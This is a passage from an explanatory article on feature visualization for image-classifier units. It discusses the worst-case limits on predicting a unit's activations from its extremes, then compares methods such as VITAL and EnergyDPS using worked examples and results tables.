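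Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any unit whose activation varies, and any method of predicting activations from the unit's extremes, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the method fails on some image. The error on that image is at least half the distance between the lowest and highest activations. No method can even guarantee to identify which of those two values a new activation is closer to. Knowing that the unit never decreases as its inputs rise doesn't help. Knowing that it is convex, so that its graph never bends downward, lowers this minimum error only to a quarter of the range. Prediction becomes reliable under much stronger assumptions, such as that the unit is a straight-line function of one variable.

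These worst-case results don't conflict with the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. The theorem implies that any given way of guessing would fail for some units, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such units. They report preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, people scored higher on units for which the gradient turned less during the first steps of optimization (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores).

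The theorem extends to a unit's most activating photographs, so it also isn't a reason to prefer photographs over optimized images. Top photographs and optimized images both leave out the middle of the unit's activation range. Plots like those for the CLIP units partly cover that middle range by sampling photographs from every level of activation.

### Causes, correlates and hypotheses

The main argument for optimized images is still that they help separate what causes a response from what merely appears alongside it, as Olah and colleagues said in 2017. The occlusion experiment tested whether this helps people in practice and found no advantage over photographs. However, a 90 × 90 square covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, so it is too coarse to separate an eye from the fur around it. Optimized images should help most with distinctions of this kind. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge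 that the fixed size and shape of the squares limit the test.

A second defense is that an optimized image can suggest an idea that nobody would have thought to test. In the TRIBE v2 study, for example, one target was the middle temporal area, which responds to motion. Although the optimizer could make only still images, all five runs produced sharp radial or diagonal streaks, like those in a long-exposure photograph. The streaks suggest that the model relies on signs of motion that a still picture can contain. This is plausible because, in earlier brain scans, still pictures that implied motion activated this area in people. One could test the idea by comparing the model's predictions for photographs of speeding and parked cars.

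The extreme activation matters little for this use, because the image only has to suggest a pattern to test on ordinary images. If the unit at the start of this section produced an image of stripes, photographs of striped things would quickly show that stripes have no effect at ordinary strengths. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

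### Matching the activations of real images

Another response to the problem is to stop maximizing and match the activations of real images instead, as Görgün and colleagues do in VITAL. They use about 50 reference photographs or patches and, in each chosen layer, minimize

$$\frac{1}{CP}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \big( a_{c,(i)} - \bar r_{c,(i)} \big)^2 ,$$

where $C$ is the number of channels, $P$ is the number of positions, $a_{c,(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest value of channel $c$ in the new image, and $\bar r_{c,(i)}$ is the average of the $i$-th largest values in the references.

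Suppose a channel has four positions and two real reference images give it the values (9, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 7, 1, 0). Sorting each list from largest to smallest and averaging gives (8, 1, 0, 0). If the new image has (2, 5, 3, 4), its largest value should rise to 8, its second largest should fall to 1 and the others should fall to 0. The loss is (9 + 9 + 9 + 4)/4 = 7.75. An image with 8 at every position would score highly under the channel objective, but its loss is 44.25 because each reference image has only one strong response.

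The table compares class images for a ResNet50. DeepInversion, an earlier method, combines the class objective with statistics of real activations. The images were evaluated with CLIP, which classified them by choosing among the class names and was not used to make them.

| Images | ResNet50 chose the right class | CLIP chose the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
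| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

VITAL's images are easier to recognize. In a study with 58 people, free descriptions of its class images also came closer to the true class name than descriptions of MACO and DeepInversion images did. For hidden units, people rated how well each image matched photographs that activated the unit, and VITAL's images again did best. The hidden-unit comparison favors VITAL because VITAL builds its images to match such photographs.

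The objective doesn't depend on where in the image each value occurs, so in the example, (8, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 8) are equally good. Görgün and colleagues attribute some of VITAL's failures, such as a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure, to this loss of local detail.

A more basic drawback is that VITAL is much less able to separate causes from correlates, since anything the reference photographs share can end up in the image. The relevance weights it uses for hidden units reduce this problem. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, adding the weights left mainly the cap and its coloring. Görgün and colleagues see a trade-off, because the whole mushroom is easier for a person to recognize but less faithful to what the classifier uses. With the weights, the result also depends on how good the relevance estimates are.

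### Staying close to natural images

Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a distribution of images. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(\mathbf{x})$ the activation of the target. They look for the distribution $q$ that reaches a chosen average activation $m$ while changing $p$ as little as possible:

$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[s(\mathbf{x})] \ge m .$$

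The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero when they are the same. The solution is

$$q(\mathbf{x}) \propto p(\mathbf{x})\,e^{\beta s(\mathbf{x})},$$

where a higher $m$ requires a higher $\beta$. Each image becomes more likely according to how strongly it activates the target, but an image that is very rare in nature stays rare unless its activation is high enough to make up for it.

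For example, suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. Keeping only the images with an activation of at least 1 gives an average activation of 1.1. The soft constraint gives the same average when $e^\beta = 11$.

| Images shown | Activation 0 | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Average | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural images | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0 |
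| Activation of at least 1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 2.30 |
| Soft constraint | 29% | 32% | 39% | 1.1 | 1.51 |
| Only the highest | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 4.61 |

The fixed cutoff mostly selects images that barely pass it. Zhou and colleagues call this boundary bias, and point out that a small change in the cutoff can replace many of the examples. The soft constraint changes smoothly with $m$ and includes more of the strongest images. But 29% of the images in the same row don't activate the target at all, so a reader would need to see several samples with their activations.

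Zhou and colleagues also argue that, even with a good prior, the image that scores highest under an objective can be unlike typical high-scoring images. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nearly every actual sequence has about 600 heads.

EnergyDPS draws samples using a diffusion model as an approximation of $p$. At each denoising step, it predicts the finished image, calculates how to change it to raise $s$, and pushes the sample slightly in that direction. It was tested on features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on one layer of a DINOv3 network, and compared with MACO and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator activate the target. All three methods were tuned to activate each feature about as strongly as its four top-activating dataset images.

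For 100 random features, four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. Two language models also rated the EnergyDPS sets highest. Average activations were similar, at 16.20, 15.34 and 16.51 respectively, so EnergyDPS didn't produce clearer images by activating the features less.

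These ratings measure clarity, not accuracy. Nobody used the images to predict how the features respond to new photographs, and the ratings didn't include sets of real photographs. The diffusion model may also add details that the feature doesn't require, which is the usual objection to strong priors. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural.

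Both alternatives give up information about the upper part of a unit's range. VITAL treats any activation above those of its references as an error, and EnergyDPS, as tested, stopped near the highest activations found in dataset images. For the unit with fur and stripes, an image with an activation of 6 that stayed close to photographs would correctly show that the unit responds to fur in photographs. It would not show that strong stripes can drive the unit much higher, which could matter once the network receives drawings or deliberately altered images. One could instead make images with target activations of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20, and mark the highest activation found in photographs. The activation at which stripes replace fur would show where the unit's ordinary behavior stops predicting its extreme behavior.
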